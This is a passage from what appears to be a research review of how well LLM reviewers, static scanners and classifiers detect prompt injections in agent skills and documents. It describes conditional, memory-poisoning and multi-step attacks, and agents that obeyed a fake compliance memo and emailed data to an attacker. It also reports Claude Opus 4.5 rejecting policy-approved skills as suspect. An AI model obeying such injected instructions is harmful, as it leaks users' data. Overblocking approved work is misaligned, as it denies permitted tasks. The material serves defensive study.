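All seven models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Even so, six of the seven rejected more than 80% of the injected skills, and none rejected more than 12% of the clean ones. These false-positive rates are lower than those of the LLM scanners on MalSkillBench, but they were measured on a narrower range of skills, since the whole benchmark uses only 23 different ones.

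Schmotz and colleagues do not report separate screening results for obvious and contextual injections, so the table does not show how much recall falls on the subtler contextual attacks. It does put a rough limit on the drop for the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, which accepted only 4.4% of all injected skills. More than half of the benchmark's injections are contextual, so if the screened skills had a similar mix, the model must have rejected most of the contextual ones too.

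The last column makes that result less impressive, because both Claude models rejected every skill whose injected action the policy had approved. In one case, Opus 4.5 described the policy as an attempted injection. A reviewer that rejects uploads to an outside server whatever the policy says will catch the malicious ones but also block the approved ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro made better use of the policy, and its rejection rate fell from 89.7% to 36.8%. The policy's wording may have looked suspicious, and Schmotz and colleagues did not try hard to make it look innocuous. However, several alternative wordings did not reliably solve the problem for Opus 4.5.

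### Older models and README files

LLM reviewers did worst in a study of README files, the guides that explain how to install and use a software project. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) edited READMEs from public projects to include instructions to leak private data. They used a prompt of two short sentences to ask six models whether each file was safe. They also tested 12 scanners, which they classify as rule-based, from LLM Guard, a toolkit by the company Protect AI.

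| Reviewer | Harmless READMEs flagged | Payload in the README | Payload in a linked file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| o3 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| LLM Guard, code scanner | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| LLM Guard, banned-words scanner | 70% | 100% | 100% |

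The two LLM Guard scanners in the table caught nearly every attack because they flagged nearly everything. Installation guides normally contain commands, file paths and web addresses, so matching on them cannot distinguish a poisoned guide from a harmless one. Eight of the other LLM Guard scanners detected no injections.

Unlike the scanners, the LLMs rarely flagged a harmless file, but only three of the six caught most of the payloads in the README itself, and none caught more than 30% of those in linked files. Kao and colleagues use "indirect" to mean that the payload is in a linked file, so their comparison tests the payload's location rather than its phrasing. The lower detection rate for linked files may also reveal little about the models' judgement, because a reviewer that received only the README could not see the payload behind the link.

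All six models are now old. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and the others from the first half of 2025. Kao and colleagues describe their minimal prompt as a lower bound on what LLM review can do, and the spread between models supports this. Human readers did no better in a related test. None of the 15 participants identified the planted instructions as suspicious, though they were reviewing the READMEs for clarity and had not been asked to look for attacks.

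### A test in which the LLM did not help

The clearest contrary evidence comes from the November 2026 study by Truong-Le and colleagues, which tested Cisco's scanner with and without its LLM on 140 skills. Recall was 0.85 with the LLM and 0.91 without it, while the false-positive rate was 0.67 with the LLM and 0.55 without it. With the LLM on, the scanner detected five fewer malicious skills and raised seven more false alarms.

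The model was Qwen3:8B, a small open model from 2025 that the team ran on its own hardware. With GPT-5.4-mini, the same scanner did much better on MalSkillBench. Truong-Le and colleagues drew half of their malicious skills and a third of their benign ones from MalSkillBench. They took most of their other benign skills from a curated public list without checking them independently. The stronger model probably explains part of the difference in results, but the benign skills also differed between the two tests.

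The two configurations also used different rules for flagging a skill. Without the LLM, a single alert of any severity was enough. With the LLM, Truong-Le and colleagues used the scanner's own verdict of safe or unsafe, which was "safe" for one malicious skill despite several medium-severity findings. This difference could explain the lost detections, even though the scanner still ran all its static checks. It does not readily explain the extra false alarms, which may have come from the small model.

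Truong-Le and colleagues built their own review system around a larger model, Qwen3.5 122B. Given only a skill's contents, it caught 54 of the 80 malicious skills and flagged 21 of the 60 benign ones. It was more selective than Cisco's scanner, which flagged more of both in each mode, but still far from accurate. With so few skills, chance could account for the gap between Cisco's two modes. The study gives good reason to doubt that adding an LLM always improves a scanner, but only weak evidence that LLMs make scanners worse.

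### Why one scanner's recall ranges from 2.5% to 91%

In *MALICIOUS SKILLBENCH*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report much lower recall for static scanning. They combined 13 public collections, including MalSkillBench and AgentTrap, and removed duplicates and skills with conflicting labels, which left 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills. They reserved three of the collections for a separate test and ran three scanners on them without an LLM. Cisco's scanner caught 2.5% of the malicious skills, SkillSpector caught none, and SkillFortify caught 25.3% but also flagged 49.9% of the benign skills.

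Cisco's scanner without its LLM has now appeared in four studies, with very different results.

| Study | Malicious / benign skills | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 839 / 545 | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Zhuang and colleagues | 91 / 50 | 28.6% | 10.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | 3,944 / 4,000 | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 80 / 60 | 91% | 55% |

Much of the difference between the top and bottom rows comes from the studies' thresholds for flagging a skill. Wang and colleagues counted a skill as flagged only if the scanner reported a high- or critical-severity finding, whereas Truong-Le and colleagues counted any alert, and more than half of their benign skills produced at least one.

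SkillSpector's result of zero may have a similar cause. Wang and colleagues counted only the skills that SkillSpector would block. Under NVIDIA's early scoring formula, a skill with no scripts and a single critical finding scores just below the threshold for "do not install". The scanners also received only each skill's main instruction file, so they had no separate scripts to check.

Subtracting the false-positive rate from the recall can show whether an LLM does more than loosen the threshold. A reviewer that flagged skills at random would score about zero. On MalSkillBench, the LLM raised this difference from 26 to 56 percentage points for Cisco's scanner and from 15 to 75 for Sentry's. In the test by Truong-Le and colleagues, the difference fell from 36 to 18. The measure is crude because it treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad, but it shows that the LLMs on MalSkillBench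 made the scanners better at telling malicious skills from benign ones.

Truong-Le and colleagues found that a large collection of YARA rules produced an average of 106 alerts on benign skills and 60 on malicious ones. On the skills they used to set thresholds, the number of YARA alerts had an AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, so no choice of threshold would make the alert count useful for detection.

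Average recall also depends on the mix of attacks. With the same rules and threshold, Cisco's static mode would have a recall of 47% on a benchmark containing only MalSkillBench's code attacks, and 19% on one containing only its malicious instructions.

The choice of benign skills matters just as much. Wang and colleagues trained a simple word-frequency classifier that flagged 9.4% of benign skills when the test skills came from the same collections as its training data, and 62.4% when they came from the three reserved collections. Its recall on the reserved collections was still 95.6%. LLM reviewers do not learn from a benchmark's training set, but their false-positive rates also depend on how many benign skills legitimately do risky things.

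A scanner can also use a capable model poorly. In *SkillGate* (2026), one scanner sent every file to GPT-5.4-mini but still performed worse than the SkillGate system, which made about a third as many LLM calls. *SkillGate* attributes this to the scanner tying the model's verdict to a strict severity rule instead of letting the model decide. In *Surviving the Router* (2026), both Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector missed every attack in static mode, and how much adding an LLM helped depended strongly on which scanner was paired with which model.

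## How much does detection fall when an instruction waits for a condition?

To measure how much detection falls, a study must compare two versions of the same document with the same payload, one in which the payload acts immediately and one in which it waits for a trigger. We found no study that runs this test on an LLM reviewer. The closest is a September 2026 study by Szczepaniak and colleagues, which ran it on trained classifiers.

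At a false-positive rate of 1%, three existing classifiers missed between 47% and 87% of the conditional instructions. They were no better at catching the immediate versions, so the condition does not seem to explain the misses. LLM reviewers have been tested only on small sets of delayed attacks, without matched immediate versions for comparison. Capable models caught every delayed attack they read, while a small model caught none.

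### How the paired test works

The test uses a generator that assembles conditional instructions from separate lists of sentence patterns, opening phrases, condition words, triggers and payloads, with about 800,000 possible combinations. Szczepaniak and colleagues tested agents on 896 pairs of instructions. For the classifiers, they drew 10,000 payloads from the same generator and phrased each one as both an immediate command and a conditional one.

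Each malicious item was a harmless document, such as an email, a Wikipedia article or a chatbot conversation, with an instruction inserted in the middle. The benign items were other, unaltered documents from the same collections. In an earlier version of the test, the malicious items were bare instructions of about 20 words, while the benign documents typically had about 120. A classifier could score nearly perfectly on that version by learning to recognise short texts.

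The final test set has 2,002 conditional instructions, 2,002 immediate ones and 3,998 benign documents. Both versions of a pair always went into the same split, training or test, but some payloads still appeared in both splits because the generator reuses sentences. Szczepaniak and colleagues removed the affected conditional instructions from the test set, which left 1,870. They could not do the same for the immediate ones, because every immediate payload in the test set also occurs in the training data. This overlap doesn't affect results for classifiers tested as released, but it makes results on immediate instructions unreliable for any classifier trained on this data.

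Two of the classifiers, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard, are small language models that read a text and return a score. The third, PIShield, feeds the text to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and applies a linear formula to the model's internal activations at the last token. None of the three had conditional instructions in its training data.

### Good ranking, poor recall

The table shows how the classifiers did on conditional instructions as released. The false-positive rates in the last column come from the benign documents.

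| Classifier | AUC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at default threshold | False positives at default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.954 | 52.7% | 16.5% | 0.1% |
| PIGuard | 0.891 | 40.5% | 47.1% | 1.4% |
| PIShield | 0.740 | 13.4% | 77.9% | 48.0% |

Prompt Guard 2 has the best AUC but the worst recall at its default threshold of 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and most of the malicious documents scored higher than most of the benign ones but still below 0.5.

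At that threshold, Prompt Guard 2 flagged only about three of the 3,998 benign documents. Lowering the threshold until it flagged 1% of them, or about 40, raised its recall from 16.5% to 52.7%. PIShield, by contrast, catches most of the attacks because its default threshold is so low that it also flags nearly half of the benign documents.

Adjusting the threshold can't fully solve the problem, because catching every conditional instruction would require Prompt Guard 2 to flag 46.0% of the benign documents, PIGuard 91.6% and PIShield 97.1%. The 1% threshold also came from the benign documents in the test, so someone using one of these classifiers would need their own benign documents to find the equivalent setting.

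### Why results on a working agent differ

Szczepaniak and colleagues also tested the classifiers on the tool outputs of an agent built on Llama-3.3-70B. The agent did office, banking, messaging and travel tasks in AgentDojo, a standard testbed, and some of its tools returned text containing the attacks. If a classifier flagged any tool output during a run, they counted the attack as blocked. They set new thresholds for this test, again aiming for 1% false positives.

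Without a classifier, 34.3% of the conditional attacks succeeded. PIGuard lowered that rate only slightly, to 31.7%, while Prompt Guard 2 lowered it to 22.7% and PIShield to 9.7%. PIShield did best even though it had been the weakest of the three on documents and had a stricter threshold than the other two.

Part of the explanation is that the texts were different. PIShield seems to respond to any instruction, malicious or not. In the document test, at its default threshold, it flagged 97.6% of the harmless texts from Alpaca, a collection of requests for training chatbots, and none of the harmless Wikipedia articles. The tool outputs were mostly structured data, in which an instruction probably stands out. Agent skills consist of instructions, so PIShield would lose this advantage and might well flag almost every harmless skill.

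The two tests also measure different things. Recall counts every malicious text equally, but about two thirds of the attacks on the agent failed even without a defence, so catching them raises recall without lowering the attack success rate. After retraining, PIGuard flagged 81% of the malicious tool outputs and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 59%, yet slightly fewer attacks succeeded with Prompt Guard 2. A buyer comparing such products therefore needs both recall and the attack success rate, measured on text that resembles what the product will read.

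### What retraining changes

Szczepaniak and colleagues next retrained the three classifiers on the training part of their paired data, which contains both immediate and conditional instructions. They also trained their own classifier, DeFuse, which splits a document into overlapping 15-word windows, with a new window starting every five words. DeFuse scores each window with a simple linear model and uses the highest score as the document's score.

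| Classifier | Recall at 1% false positives, as released | Same, retrained | Attack success, as released | Same, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 52.7% | 87.8% | 22.7% | 7.5% |
| PIGuard | 40.5% | 89.5% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| PIShield | 13.4% | 99.2% | 9.7% | 29.2% |
| DeFuse | – | 99.6% | – | 25.8% |

The four classifiers now caught from 88% to at least 99% of the conditional instructions in documents. Only the training had changed for Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard, so their earlier misses were not due to a basic inability to recognise conditional instructions.

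The two classifiers that did best on documents did worst on the agent. PIShield did poorly there because its formula didn't suit the longer inputs. Szczepaniak and colleagues had refitted it on texts cut off at 256 tokens, then ran it on tool outputs of up to 4,096 tokens.

How well DeFuse protects against attacks depends on how many false alarms an operator can tolerate. It gave 4.5% of the harmless tool outputs scores of 0.9999 or more, and with so many scores that close together, no threshold produced a false-positive rate of 1%. The procedure fell back on a stricter threshold that flagged only 0.1% of harmless outputs, and 25.8% of the attacks succeeded. At a false-positive rate of 5%, only 3.0% succeeded.

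These gains also depend on attacks resembling the training data. The same generator produced the training and test instructions, and Szczepaniak and colleagues describe the improvement as strictly in-distribution. To test DeFuse on less familiar phrasing, they withheld 30% of every list in the generator from training, then tested it on the withheld patterns, condition words, triggers and payloads. With the instructions placed in 100-word emails, DeFuse caught 88.0% at a false-positive rate of 4.7%, even though the attacks had the same kinds of goals as before. In a similar test with familiar components, it had caught all of them at a false-positive rate of 3.6%. Szczepaniak and colleagues did not test an attacker who rewords the condition to avoid detection.

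Retraining also made two of the classifiers flag harmless text. After three passes through the training data, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 47.2% of the harmless Wikipedia articles and PIGuard flagged 39.2%. Prompt Guard 2 had flagged none of them after one pass. Its overall F1 was slightly higher after the third pass, so someone who chose a version by F1 alone would have picked the one with far more false positives on these articles.

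None of the benign documents were agent skills, which may be the most serious limitation for anyone who wants to screen skills. DeFuse learned to separate conditional commands from ordinary emails, which contain few such commands. Harmless skills contain many, so a classifier that has learned to recognise the sentence structure could flag most skills.

### Why long documents cause more false alarms

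DeFuse's false-positive rate also depends heavily on document length. DeFuse flags a document if any window scores above the threshold, so each additional window adds another chance of a false positive.

Suppose that DeFuse wrongly flags a harmless window with probability p. It passes that window with probability 1 − p. If mistakes in different windows are independent, it passes all N windows of a harmless document with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore:

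document false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Szczepaniak and colleagues give the example of a document of 2,000 words, which has 402 windows when it includes an injected instruction. With p = 0.01, the formula gives 1 − 0.99⁴⁰² ≈ 0.98. An error rate of 1% per window becomes a false-positive rate of 98% per document. (A harmless document of that length has four fewer windows, which makes no practical difference.)

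Neighbouring windows share ten of their 15 words, so errors on them can't be fully independent, but the formula still fits the measurements well. The table compares the share of harmless emails that DeFuse flagged at its default threshold with the share the formula predicts for p = 0.02, a value chosen here to fit the data.

| Words | Windows | Flagged, measured | Flagged, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
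| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 30.5% |
| 250 | 48 | 58.4% | 62.1% |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 86.2% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% | 99.97% |

DeFuse's ability to rank documents hardly suffered. Its AUC was still 0.998 at 2,000 words. What fails is the use of one threshold for documents of every length. To keep the false-positive rate at α for a document with N windows, the rate per window has to be:

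p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N)

For a 5% false-positive rate and 402 windows, p is about 0.00013, or one mistake in roughly 7,800 windows. A threshold that strict is achievable on this data. DeFuse caught 96.8% of the attacks at 2,000 words with a threshold that flagged none of the 500 harmless documents, although that threshold came from the test documents.

A threshold tuned on short documents can fail badly on long ones. Szczepaniak and colleagues set a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless emails, then found that it flagged 46.0% of full-length Wikipedia articles and 83.9% of full-length government reports. When they cut the documents to 100 words and set the threshold the same way, the rates were 8.5% and 5.5%, so length rather than subject caused most of the increase. At its default threshold, DeFuse would probably flag nearly every harmless skill of 1,000 words or more, even if skills contained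 no more conditional sentences than emails do.

The same arithmetic applies to an LLM reviewer that judges a skill piece by piece and flags it on the highest score. Etteib and colleagues' system, Locate-and-Judge, works this way but sends only a few top-ranked passages to its judge. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages, judging five per skill gives a false-positive rate of about 5%, while judging 60 would give about 45%. A reviewer that reads the whole skill and gives one verdict doesn't accumulate errors this way, but the surrounding harmless text may make an attack harder to detect.

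### SkillSieve's perfect score

Hou and Yang's results seem to show no fall in detection when an instruction waits for a condition. They made 100 malicious skills, 20 for each of five evasion techniques, including conditional triggers and time delays. SkillSieve, their pipeline of static rules followed by LLMs, detected all 100.

In Hou and Yang's analysis of each technique, the static rules "conditional_trigger" and "time_delay" caught the conditional sample and the delayed one. Each scored 0.70 in the first layer, far above the cut-off of 0.3, while a sample with an encoded payload scored 0.35 and one with its logic split across files scored 0.40. Signature scanning can evidently catch a waiting instruction if whoever wrote the rules anticipated what its trigger would look like.

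Hou and Yang made the samples for a scanner that already had a rule for each kind of trigger, so the test cannot show how well SkillSieve would detect a trigger that its rules do not anticipate. In all 100 samples, the payload is credential theft inserted into a harmless skill. The test has no matching samples without a trigger, so it cannot show whether the condition made detection harder or easier.

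Twenty samples per technique is also a small sample. Even if they were independent, detecting all 20 would be compatible with a true recall of about 84%. Generated variants of one technique resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than 20 separate attacks would.

The result is also almost no evidence of how well LLM reviewers detect these instructions. Hou and Yang credit only the first layer with detecting the conditional and delayed samples. In normal operation, that layer passes suspicious skills to the LLMs, which can clear them, and the published analysis doesn't include the LLMs' verdicts on these samples.

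Rules that look for triggers raise false alarms. The time-delay rule was meant for Python code that checks the clock, but it wrongly flagged timestamps in the Feishu packages. Hou and Yang did not measure how often either rule flags harmless skills that contain conditions, which would be the most useful number for judging whether this approach is practical.

Hou and Yang call time-delayed attacks the hardest case for every method, because the malicious logic looks inactive when a scanner examines it. This is a bigger problem for testing by execution than for reading, because a reader also sees the dormant part if it is in the file.

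### What LLM reviewers have caught

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on LLM reviewers. The attack is a document that imitates an internal compliance memo and asks for outgoing email to be copied to an outside address. The agent finds the memo in one session, saves its rule to memory, and acts on the rule in a later session, after the original conversation is gone.

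Leong first used Qwen2.5, a small model with seven billion parameters, to judge each document the agent retrieved. It judged the memo 120 times and never flagged it. Leong then tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the memo and on harmless compliance documents. Each model flagged the memo in all 50 trials and raised no false alarms in 50 trials on the harmless documents. Their developers have since released stronger models.

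The contrast suggests that a capable model can see through official-sounding language that fools a small one. The evidence about recall in general is weak, because all 50 trials used the same memo and the harmless documents came from a pool of only ten. The small judge also had a different prompt and let documents through if it failed to return a readable answer, so size may not be the only cause of the difference. Leong did not test a version of the memo with an instruction that takes effect immediately, so these results cannot show whether the delay affected detection.

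Leong's tests of agents also show that detection depends heavily on whether the model is asked to look for attacks. As a judge, GPT-5.1 flagged the memo every time. When it worked as the agent and was not asked to look for attacks, it saved the attacker's address and sent email there in all ten runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also been a perfect judge, saved the address in all ten runs and sent email to it in five. An agent's failure to resist an attack is therefore poor evidence that the same model would miss it as a reviewer. Some models did recognise the memo during ordinary work. Claude Opus 4.5 never saved the rule, and in eight of ten runs it said it was declining to.

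*SkillVetBench* includes nine skills that poison an agent's memory, so that the harm can come in a later session. Its LLM judge rated all nine as suspicious or malicious, while VirusTotal flagged three and another scanner, ClawScan, flagged one. The judge also made no mistakes on the rest of the labelled set of 78 malicious and 22 benign skills. A plain LLM prompt without examples missed 26% of the malicious skills in the same set, so the perfect score depends on how the judge works. Memory poisoning isn't the same as a conditional instruction, and nine skills are too few to estimate recall.

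Li and colleagues measured how much three defences helped against sleeper attacks, which plant text in one interaction and take effect in another. They ran 450 attacks against each of four agents.

| Defence | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 31.8% |
| Safety rules added to the agent's prompt | 21.4% |
| Llama Guard reviews tool outputs | 19.8% |
| AgentDoG reviews tool outputs and changes to memory and skills | 16.4% |

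Llama Guard is Meta's safety classifier, used here in a 12-billion-parameter version, and AgentDoG is a four-billion-parameter model for monitoring agents. When Llama Guard classifies a tool output as unsafe, the agent still receives it with a warning attached, whereas AgentDoG can stop the agent from saving a suspicious instruction. That may explain why AgentDoG did better overall despite being smaller. On Qwen3.5-Flash, though, 9.8% of attacks succeeded with Llama Guard and 11.3% with AgentDoG.

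These are attack success rates, so they don't measure how many attacks the guards recognised. An agent might ignore Llama Guard's warning, or resist an attack that the guard missed. A third of the attacks plant a false fact and contain no instruction that waits for a condition. Still, even the best defence only halved the success rate, and between 11% and 22% of the attacks succeeded against each agent. Li and colleagues did not run the guards on attacks that act immediately, so their results don't show the effect of the delay either.

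### Unfamiliar wording or the condition itself?

Szczepaniak and colleagues' pairs can distinguish between the two explanations for trained classifiers. If the condition hides an attack, the classifiers as released should catch fewer conditional instructions than immediate ones. The table gives the classifiers' recall on each version at the default thresholds.

| Classifier | Immediate | Conditional |
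|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | about 11% | 16.5% |
| PIGuard | 24.0% | 47.1% |
| PIShield | 77.9% | 77.9% |

Szczepaniak and colleagues report that Prompt Guard 2 caught 13.6% of the immediate and conditional versions combined, and 16.5% of the conditional ones alone. These rates give an estimate of about 11% for the immediate ones.

None of the three classifiers did worse on the conditional version, and PIGuard caught it about twice as often as the immediate one. Szczepaniak and colleagues write that conditional phrasing gets past defences at least as often as immediate phrasing at every layer they measured, but their own paired results for classifiers contradict this. The claim holds for the agents in the study, which carried out the same malicious goals more often when the instruction was conditional. A condition can therefore make an attack more likely to succeed without making it harder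 to detect.

A condition might even help a classifier, because it makes the instruction longer and gives it a recognisable sentence structure. Szczepaniak and colleagues point to both features when explaining why detectors do well after retraining. SkillSieve's rule for conditional triggers uses the same structure.

Unfamiliarity accounts for much more. Retraining raised recall at 1% false positives by 35 percentage points for Prompt Guard 2 and by 49 for PIGuard. The low recall on immediate instructions indicates that the classifiers were unfamiliar with the whole test, in which a short, plainly worded request sits in the middle of an unrelated document, and not just with the conditions. After retraining, PIGuard caught 94.7% of the conditional instructions and 94.3% of the immediate ones at its default threshold, although overlap between the training and test payloads inflates the second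 figure. DeFuse's drop from 100% to 88.0% on new phrasing suggests that wording still matters even for a classifier trained on conditional attacks.

Based on the available evidence, the condition accounts for essentially none of the shortfall in detection by trained classifiers. This conclusion covers only the triggers tested, which mostly concern what the user says or asks for. Szczepaniak and colleagues left triggers based on a date or the user's identity to later work.

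This result may not extend to LLM reviewers. They judge whether an instruction makes sense for its stated purpose, and a condition could affect that judgement in either direction. A note-taking skill that copies notes only in certain circumstances may look more suspicious than one that always does so, because a genuine backup would have no reason to wait. But a well-chosen condition could also make the copying look like a sensible exception. Szczepaniak and colleagues offer their 896 matched pairs to vetted researchers on request, so those researchers could test this simply by running an LLM reviewer on both versions of each pair.

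## Why do multi-step attacks escape some reviewers and not others?

A multi-step attack tends to escape when each part looks ordinary and the reviewer judges the parts one at a time. But some reviewers do catch split attacks. In MalSkillBench, scanners caught attacks split between instructions and scripts more often than attacks written only as instructions.

The parts of a multi-step attack can be in different files of one package, in different packages, or in successive tasks that an agent carries out. Most skill scanners receive one whole package at a time, so they receive every part of an attack within one package but only a fragment of an attack spread across several. A filter that checks each task just before the agent performs it receives only a fragment of an attack spread across tasks.

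### Split attacks that scanners caught more easily

MalSkillBench includes 568 generated skills with a split attack. In each one, the instructions have the agent prepare something, such as a downloaded file or a configuration file, and a script then uses it to complete the harmful action. The table gives the recall Guo and colleagues measured for each type of attack.

| Scanner | Instructions only | Code only | Split between both |
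|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 97.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 74.8% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Cisco with LLM | 83.1% | 96.5% | 98.9% |
| Cisco, static mode | 18.7% | 46.9% | 72.0% |

Guo and colleagues explain that a split attack eventually exposes executable code or a download, whereas an attack made only of instructions can stay entirely in prose. All four scanners received the whole package.

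Cisco's static mode cannot work out how an instruction and a script fit together, yet it caught 72.0% of the split attacks because one conspicuous part was enough to match a rule. It did best, at 77.3%, when the instructions fetched a file for the script to run. These results show that the attacks had conspicuous parts, but they are weaker evidence of whether the scanners connected those parts.

The comparison with instruction-only attacks also exaggerates the advantage, because the payloads differ. The split attacks cover nine behaviours, such as data theft and malware delivery. The instruction-only attacks cover the same nine plus six that target the agent's own reasoning, including the content manipulation that two of the LLM scanners mostly missed. Those six account for 940 of the 1,300 generated instruction-only skills. Code-only attacks are a fairer comparison because they cover the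 same nine behaviours as the split attacks. Compared with code-only attacks, split attacks lowered recall by at most 0.1 percentage points for the three scanners with an LLM.

### Why separate verdicts miss a chain of ordinary parts

Suppose that a reviewer judges each part of a bundle separately and flags the bundle if it flags any part. Suppose also that every part of the attacker's chain looks like a benign part, so the reviewer flags it with the same probability p as a benign one. If the verdicts are independent, the formula for false alarms in long documents applies here too, and the probability of flagging a bundle of n parts is:

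1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This formula also applies to harmless bundles. With a false-positive rate of 2% per part, the chance of wrongly flagging a bundle is 1 − 0.98² = 3.96% for two parts and 1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.76% for four.

| Parts | Chains flagged | Benign bundles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 7.8% |

Recall nearly doubles when the chain has four parts instead of two, but so does the false alarm rate on benign bundles. Lowering the threshold doesn't help either, because a reviewer that flagged 20% of benign parts would flag 59% of both four-part chains and four-part benign bundles. These figures assume that the verdicts on the parts are independent. If verdicts within a bundle tend to agree, both rates fall, but they stay equal as long as the verdicts agree to the same degree in chains and in benign bundles.

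A reviewer catches many more chains when one part looks suspicious on its own. If it flags that part half the time and each of the other three parts 2% of the time, it catches 1 − 0.5 × 0.98³, or 53%, of the chains while flagging only 7.8% of benign bundles. MalSkillBench's split attacks seem to contain such a part.

The formula doesn't apply to a reviewer that reads all the parts together, because it can judge how they relate. In the notes skill, it can examine why a script sends every note to an address stored in another file, but only testing can show whether it notices the connection.

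Guo and colleagues tried to get the same benefit by pairing scanners built for ordinary software packages with detectors built for prompt injection and combining their verdicts. When a flag from either tool was enough, one pair caught every malicious skill but also flagged every benign one. When both tools had to agree, some pairs raised no false alarms but caught 5% or less of the malicious skills. They conclude that the evidence lies in the relationship between a skill's code and its instructions, which neither tool examines.

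That conclusion is plausible, but the test supports it only weakly because most of these tools performed poorly on their own. SAP-DT, the package scanner in the pair that flagged everything, flagged 3,858 of the 4,000 benign skills by itself. Guo and colleagues got more informative results when they added one tool of each type to Sentry's full scanner, which was already good. The best pair under the either-tool rule had an F1 of 88.5%, almost the same as the 88.6% for Sentry's scanner alone.

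### Prose and code in one package

The chains in MalSkillBench left obvious traces. *SkillMutator* (Kim, Song and Shin, 2026) tested chains that leave far fewer. Language models altered 17 of Anthropic's official skills so that the harm depends on how the written instructions and the scripts work together. Whenever one of three scanners caught an altered skill, the model revised it, for up to five attempts in total. The benchmark therefore measures scanners against an attacker who can see their results, and Kim and colleagues describe the rates for the rule-based and commercial scanners as a lower bound.

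Three models of different strength wrote the attacks. The table shows how many of each model's attacks the reviewers detected.

| Reviewer | Attacks by GPT-4o-mini (48) | Attacks by GPT-5.4-mini (63) | Attacks by GPT-5.4 (76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.6% | 88.9% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.2% | 71.4% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.4% | 9.5% | 23.7% |
| PIGuard (trained classifier) | 39.6% | 4.8% | 17.1% |
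| Snyk Agent Scan | 16.7% | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| skill-security-scan (signatures) | 2.1% | 6.4% | 7.9% |

Signature scanning caught almost no attacks once the attacker removed the conspicuous links. The three LLM reviewers could examine both the prose and the code, but GPT-4o-mini still missed most of the attacks. Seeing both helps little if a model can't work out what they do together.

Small open models did even worse at first. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with seven billion parameters, detected 17.1% of the attacks by GPT-5.4. Kim and colleagues then trained it on written analyses by GPT-5.4, each of which went through four phases:

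1. State the skill's purpose in a few words and list the operations that this purpose requires.
2. Search every file for operations that go beyond the list.
3. Group the evidence from prose and code under nine security principles, such as whether an action fits the declared purpose.
4. Assign the violations to 13 categories of attack, using only evidence already gathered.

After training, the same model detected 67 of the 76 attacks (88.2%), compared with 66 for GPT-5.4. Other small models also improved greatly, though by different amounts.

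| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 17.1% | 88.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9% | 82.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.3% | 72.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 59.2% |

Kim and colleagues trained versions of the Qwen model on shorter analyses and added the phases back one at a time to find out which ones mattered.

| Version of the Qwen model | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Phase 1 only | 1.3% |
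| Phases 1 and 2 | 25.0% |
| Phases 1 to 3 | 57.9% |
| All four phases | 67.1% |
| Missing attack labels added to the training data | 79.0% |
| Answer forced to begin at phase 4 | 88.2% |

The largest gain came with phase 3, which brings together evidence from different files. That fits the argument for joint review, but the comparison is imperfect because a model trained only on phase 1 learns to describe a skill's purpose, so its reports would seldom mention an attack. To get the best result, Kim and colleagues made the model start its answer at phase 4, so it no longer wrote out the first three phases. The phases evidently helped as training material. It is less clear whether a reviewer has to work through them on each skill, since forcing the answer to begin at phase 4 lowered the detection rates of the other three models.

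The headline figure has other limits. The training and test attacks came from different skills, but GPT-5.4 wrote both through the same process, which gave the trained model an advantage over GPT-5.4 as a reviewer. Scoring was also generous. A judge model received a description of the planted attack and decided whether the reviewer's report contained evidence of it, so a long report that raised many concerns had more chances to score. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, the trained model scored 85.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 81.6%.

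The trained model flagged 73 of 100 skills that ClawHub had labelled suspicious and raised eight unsupported alarms on 100 that ClawHub had labelled clean. Kim and colleagues did not run the general-purpose models on these skills, so we can't tell from their study which reviewer best separates good skills from bad ones.

### Tasks that pass one at a time

An attack spread across several tasks may involve no malicious skill or document. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, a paper by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues for a 2026 symposium of the AI society AAAI, covers such attacks. A user sends one ordinary-sounding office request, and a planning model divides it into three tasks for other agents. In one example, the tasks are to retrieve customer records, reformat them, and publish them to an outside reporting service. Each task is routine, but together they send personal data out of the company without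 the approval its policy requires.

The study used 14 such requests from finance, information security and human resources, which produced 42 tasks. Ahad and colleagues write that every task passed six families of safety classifier, but only four families flagged nothing. The other two, WildGuard and Prompt Guard, were no more accurate than chance. WildGuard flagged 16 of the 42 tasks in the harmful plans and 7 of the 24 in benign plans. Prompt Guard, which read whole plans, flagged 11 of the 14 harmful ones and all eight benign ones.

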